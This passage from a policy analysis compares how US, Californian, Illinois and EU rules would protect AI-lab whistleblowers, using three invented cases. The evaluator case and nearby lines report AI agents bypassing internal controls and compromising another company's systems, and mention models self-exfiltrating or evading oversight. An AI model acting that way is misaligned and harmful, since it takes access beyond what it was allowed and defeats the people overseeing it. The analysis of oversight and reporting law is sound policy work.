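Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it fails to address several ways AI companies keep staff quiet. They first object that it helps only after someone has spoken. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask every new employee to sign one that appears to forbid such reports. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage people even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

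The SEC's Rule 21F-17, one of the rules behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, prohibits companies from imposing confidentiality agreements that impede reports to the SEC, even if the agreements silence no one. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies can comply by adding a sentence that exempts reports to the authorities, so they can still protect their trade secrets in the ordinary way. But Sayidali and colleagues write that companies keep using these agreements despite the rule, so copying it for AI would not be enough unless an agency enforced it.

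The second gap concerns people the company does not pay. Gitau and colleagues describe a researcher at an independent evaluation organisation that tests a lab's model before release under an unpaid partnership. She may discover that the lab has published only the favourable results. Because she is neither its employee nor its contractor, the lab could cut off her access without breaking the bill's rules. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would still exclude researchers who probe public chatbots without an invitation, although Sayidali and colleagues are worried about them too.

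A narrow definition of who is covered can leave whistleblowers unprotected, as happened in financial law. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. After the senators who wrote the provision protested, Congress extended it to subsidiaries' employees in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley also covers contractors' employees.

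A reasonable objection to extending the AI bill in this way is that labs might admit fewer outside testers, or only those they expected to be friendly, if they could be sued for ending a tester's access. The objection would be much weaker if the law required outside testing, which is now mostly up to the labs.

The third gap is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. The bill doubles "back pay" without defining it, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. If they don't, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly what she had lost in total. Gitau and colleagues estimate that such a remedy could cover only 20–30% of the real harm. That estimate is more plausible for senior staff with several years of unvested shares. They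 also point out that $600,000 is trivial for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, which is more than $600,000 an hour.

Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation. AI companies put a price on their private shares whenever they arrange a sale for staff, which weakens any objection that the shares can't be valued reliably. The bill may already allow courts to compensate for lost equity, so the sentence would mainly let researchers know this before they decide to report.

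Gitau and colleagues also propose fining a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. They would let foreign staff stay and work in the United States while a complaint is pending, because workers on employer-sponsored visas can lose their right to remain in the country if they lose their jobs.

Their most ambitious proposal is to protect people who go public when official channels have failed, when reporting would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. This resembles the EU directive and the fourth request in the Right to warn letter. They call it unprecedented in the United States, which is not quite right, because the federal employees' law protects public disclosures, such as Teresa Chambers's comments to a newspaper, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids them. Congress would be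 giving AI workers a freedom that many civil servants already have.

### Two other drafts, and the state laws they could override

Two broader proposals also include whistleblower protections. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of nearly 270 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Among other things, it would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Sayidali and colleagues call its whistleblower section progress "to an extent", which is more cautious praise than they give Grassley's bill.

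Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists protecting whistleblowers among the duties the bill would place on the largest developers, along with testing their models and publishing safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. That legal duty could give them some of the standing that unpaid outsiders lack under Grassley's bill.

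New federal duties would also make Grassley's bill more useful. The first type of AI violation it covers is any breach of federal law, so if Congress required companies to report safety incidents, an employee could report a company that hid one without having to argue about how dangerous the incident was.

But both drafts would override some state laws. The House draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that states could still regulate models after deployment and pass laws of "general applicability". Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

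Federal preemption would threaten SB 53 more than New York's section 740, which applies to every industry and would probably survive either draft. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules, staff in California would have fewer breaches to report, even under the state's general whistleblower statute. If it also overrode SB 53's whistleblower sections, a California engineer who reported a danger that broke no law would have only whatever protection the federal act provided. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to support Grassley's bill and to oppose federal preemption of state law.

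## How would the same concern fare under each set of rules?

Whether a worker can safely report a danger depends on what she has seen, whom she works for and whom she tells. This section applies four sets of rules to three invented cases: the Seoul commitments without any supporting law, the EU Code together with the Whistleblower Directive, SB 53 together with California's general whistleblower statute, and Senator Grassley's federal bill, assuming Congress passes it as introduced. The worker is employed in Paris under the EU rules and in San Francisco under SB 53.

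### An evaluator who distrusts a test environment

An evaluator is preparing to test how well a group of AI agents can hack. She thinks the test environment is not properly cut off from the internet, so the agents could get out and damage other companies' systems. She expects losses of a few million dollars and no deaths. Her manager listens, decides that fixing the problem would take too long, and schedules the test for Friday. The company has broken no law.

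In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, so one of its evaluators could have had the same concern before the incident.

If the evaluator keeps quiet, outsiders may never hear of the problem. Merken and Scarcella explain that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under US law to disclose it, unless the behaviour causes something like a data breach or a loss to investors.

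Under the Seoul commitments alone, the evaluator has nobody to turn to except the manager who has already refused. The signatories promised to assess risks and invest in security, but not to give an evaluator a second hearing. They did promise to encourage reports from third parties, so an engineer at a company the agents broke into would have a better claim to a hearing than she would, even though she predicted the break-in. Her employer could dismiss her without breaking any promise it made in Seoul, and the commitments would give her no remedy.

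In Paris she could use the company's internal channel or write anonymously to the AI Office. Whether the Directive protects her depends on what she reasonably believes about the law. METR notes that companies that sign the Code must defend their models against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. From this she could reasonably infer that the AI Act's security duty requires a better-isolated test environment, and she would keep her protection even if a court later disagreed. If she wrote that the company had met every legal duty and the test was still unsafe, she would have reported no breach, and the Directive would not protect her. A lawyer would probably advise her to describe the problem as a suspected infringement.

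The Code's own wording suits her better because it covers information about systemic risks and lists loss of control as one of them. But the Code mentions non-retaliation only as an example, so she could not sue over it.

SB 53 would not protect her. A few million dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, and she expects no deaths. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law also doesn't protect people who warn that a critical safety incident might happen, even if they warn only their own company. The anonymous internal process isn't meant for her either, since it takes only reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act. The Institute notes that in New York, a risk of significant harm to a single person can be enough.

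Lowering California's threshold would help her, but it would not help someone who foresaw an attack that a criminal directed at every step, because SB 53 excludes such attacks. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that laws protect reports of danger to public safety, health and national security "independent of pathway", so whistleblowers would not have to fit a danger into one of the statute's categories.

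The federal bill would help her most. She could tell a federal regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. She has a good argument that the danger is substantial and specific, because she can name the flaw, the likely victims and the day of the test. Her manager's refusal helps her too, because one of the bill's conditions is that the employer failed to respond appropriately. If the company dismissed her, she could complain to the Department of Labor and seek her job back with double her lost pay.

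The bill would not give her an anonymous channel. She could send an unsigned letter, but a later retaliation claim would then be harder to win, because she would have to prove that her employer had guessed she wrote it.

Her position would also change after a first escape. Merken and Scarcella describe a separate federal proposal that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. If Congress passed both bills and the company hid an escape attempt, the evaluator could report a breach of federal law without having to argue about how serious the danger was.

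### An engineer who finds a broken promise

A product engineer learns that his company released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires before every major release. He does not work on safety and does not know whether the model is dangerous, only that the company did not follow its framework.

A company that skips a test without telling anyone clearly breaches the Seoul commitments. Each signatory promised to adhere to its commitments on risk, and AGORA's copy of the text also includes a promise to explain changes in approach through public updates, with reasons. But the engineer can take the breach only to the company, and his chances depend on what it has set up. Anthropic, for example, has a published policy for such reports, though the Seoul commitments did not require one, and he could not use them to enforce it.

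SB 53 suits this case best because it makes a large developer's published framework binding. The engineer is not one of SB 53's covered employees, but the general statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and breaching the framework is one. He can report it to a manager, the Attorney General or another government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI writes that if the company retaliated, he would have the same favourable burden of proof as a covered employee and could also ask for a temporary court order.

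Anonymity is less certain. SB 53 only requires companies to offer the anonymous internal process to covered employees. The Institute thinks other staff can most likely use it to report violations, but it is not clear that every company will let them. The Institute also expects companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. In this case, only a handful of people may know that the company skipped the test.

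The engineer's protection also depends on what the company wrote, since the company could have deleted the requirement before the release and explained why. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has warned that protecting only reports of broken company policies could lead companies to take more risk overall. It notes that under existing laws covering dangers that aren't illegal, protection depends on how serious and likely the danger is, not on whether the company followed its policy.

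That approach would avoid the bad incentive but would not help the engineer, who knows about a missing test but not about a danger. He needs a law that protects reports of broken commitments, while the evaluator in the first case needs one that protects reports of danger. SB 53 protects both kinds of report, but its threshold for danger is too high for the evaluator to use it.

In Paris, the engineer would first have to know that the company had broken its commitments. A signatory to the Code must give its framework to the AI Office, but must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR adds that the Code encourages companies to explain the framework to their staff but does not require it. In this case the company has published its framework, so he can compare it with what happened.

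Signatories must carry out their frameworks, so skipping the test breaches the Code. This is not automatically an infringement of the AI Act, but the Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, and this company said it would do so by following its framework. The engineer would therefore have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. He could report it to the AI Office anonymously, and French law would protect him from retaliation if the company found out.

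He might not need to take any documents. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. A short message with the name of the model and the missing test could be enough for officials to ask for that record. This would reduce the risk to trade secrets and the chance that the company accuses him of theft.

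The federal bill is weakest here, because the company has broken its own framework and a state law but apparently not a federal one. The engineer cannot easily claim a substantial and specific danger, because he does not know what the missing test would have shown.

If the company told customers that it tested every model as its framework requires, the engineer might also argue that he reasonably believed it had deceived them. Merken and Scarcella write that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue companies for deceptive practices, which could include claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. But the engineer would also have to persuade a court that a general consumer law counts as federal law on AI for the bill's purposes. He would have the same remedies as the evaluator if the court agreed, and no remedies if it didn't.

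From 2028, Illinois will have a second way to discover a skipped test. Its SB 315, which resembles California's law, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks, and the auditor must report any material departures. METR points out that these audits cover procedure, not whether the models are safe, but they could still catch a skipped test. If the auditor found one, the engineer's report would matter less, and if he had already made a report, he would have evidence to support it.

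### A contractor and a former researcher

Two people know that a company published a misleading account of a test result. One is a contractor who ran the test and wants to tell the authorities without losing her contract. The other is a researcher who has since left the company and signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep his shares. He wants to tell the authorities and then write about it in a newspaper.

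The Seoul commitments offer the contractor a little more than the researcher, but only if she counts as a third party. Signatories promised to encourage third parties to find and report problems, which fits a contractor who finds a flaw in a model but not one who accuses the company of misleading the public. The commitments do not mention contracts, so they would not stop the company from enforcing the researcher's agreement. He would have to rely on a promise from the company itself. Anthropic, for example, has publicly renounced these agreements, as the Future of Life Institute highlighted in its summer 2025 index.

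The EU rules treat both people almost as well as current employees. The Directive covers contractors and former staff, and both can use the AI Office's anonymous tool. If the company did not renew the contractor's contract after her report, it would have to show another reason. The researcher could report the breach despite his agreement, and could take it to a newspaper if the authorities failed to act in time. But he would have no protection for an article calling the whole company reckless.

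If the contractor had worked from San Francisco under a Californian contract, she would probably have to look to California for protection.

SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the contractor may be reporting a clear violation. She can call the Attorney General's hotline, as anyone can, but the company could end her contract the next day because neither SB 53 nor the general statute covers contractors.

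The researcher is in a better but still uncertain position under SB 53, which forbids a developer to enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General. He worked on safety when he signed the agreement, so he has a good argument that the company cannot use it against him for making such a report. The company could reply that the statute does not mention former employees. His argument would not cover the newspaper article.

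The federal bill is better on who qualifies because it explicitly covers contractors and former employees. The text published by the U.S. Congress bans discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment" and in a contractor's terms of work, and it forbids employers to blacklist people. The protection for post-employment terms may matter most to the researcher. If the company barred him from selling his shares because he had spoken to a regulator, he could argue that it had changed those terms to punish him.

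The bill might not protect a contractor who works through a staffing agency. It defines an employer partly as someone who pays a person for work, so the AI company could claim that her only employer is the agency that pays her. Congress could avoid a repeat of the Sarbanes-Oxley disputes by extending the definition to companies that direct a person's work.

Both would still have to show that the bill covers what they reported. A misleading safety report violates California law, but under the federal bill they would need to connect it to a federal offence, such as deceiving consumers, or to a substantial and specific danger. The contractor could therefore be unprotected under both, because California law does not cover her and the federal bill, which does, may not cover what she reported.

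Legal advice matters most to people in this position, who may have no protection at all. METR says that consulting a lawyer before making a report, even an internal one, can help ensure that the law protects it. METR also lists organisations that can help people find a lawyer, including the LASST AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, which can also pay legal costs.

### The letter's requests against the four regimes

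The table below shows how far each set of rules would require or commit a company to do what *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls for.

| Request | Seoul commitments | EU Code and Directive | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested equity for it | Not met: companies promised nothing about contracts. | Partly met: no agreement can block a protected report, but a company can still forbid general criticism. | Partly met: companies cannot use contracts to stop covered employees reporting to officials, but can still forbid public criticism. | Partly met: workers cannot sign away their rights, and former staff qualify, but public criticism has no protection. |
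| A verifiably anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Not met: no process for staff. | Partly met: the AI Office takes anonymous reports, but companies need not do so in every country and no independent body is involved. | Partly met: large developers must run an anonymous process and brief their directors, but it need not be verifiable or include an independent body. | Not met: the bill protects people who report but sets up no process. |
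| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns with the public, board, regulators and independent experts | Not met: the promise of internal accountability does not extend to staff concerns. | Partly met: the Directive protects reports of breaches, but the Code treats openness to challenge only as an example. | Partly met: protected reports can go to managers and officials, but not to the public or independent experts. | Partly met: reports can go to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the public or independent experts. |
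| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes have failed | Not met: no mention of retaliation. | Partly met: the Directive protects publication of breaches, but not of dangers that break no law. | Not met: the press and public are not protected recipients. | Not met: the press and public are not protected recipients. |

No set of rules fully meets any of the four requests. The fourth is met least, because only the EU rules give any protection to a person who publishes confidential information as a last resort.

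### Going to the public

The EU's mark for the fourth request is the hardest to decide. There is a good case for "met", because the Directive's rules on going public are close to the letter's request and a worker can enforce them in court.

But the danger has to come from a breach of EU law. Even if the evaluator in the first case were right that Friday's test was an imminent danger to other companies, the Directive would not protect her for telling a newspaper unless the company had broken a rule or she had reasonable grounds to think it had. That leaves out many of the unregulated risks that worried the letter's signatories.

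The Code could fill that gap if its example on retaliation covers people who go to the press, but signatories do not have to adopt the example. "Partly met" is therefore the fairest mark for the EU rules as a whole.

The two American marks need a smaller qualification. California's general statute protects an employee who gives evidence of lawbreaking to a public body holding a hearing, and the federal bill would protect a worker who gave information to a committee of Congress. Journalists could report the testimony if the hearing were open. But officials decide whether to hold a hearing and whom to call. A worker whose reports they had ignored could not count on being called, and the letter's fourth request was meant for workers in that position.

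Illinois may go further than either. SB 315 will amend the state's general whistleblower law to protect anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the new Act. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the press or the public. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state within 72 hours. An engineer in Chicago who told a newspaper that her company had hidden such an incident might then have a claim that an engineer in San Francisco would not. Like the Directive, the amendment would not protect her if the danger she revealed did not involve a violation of law.
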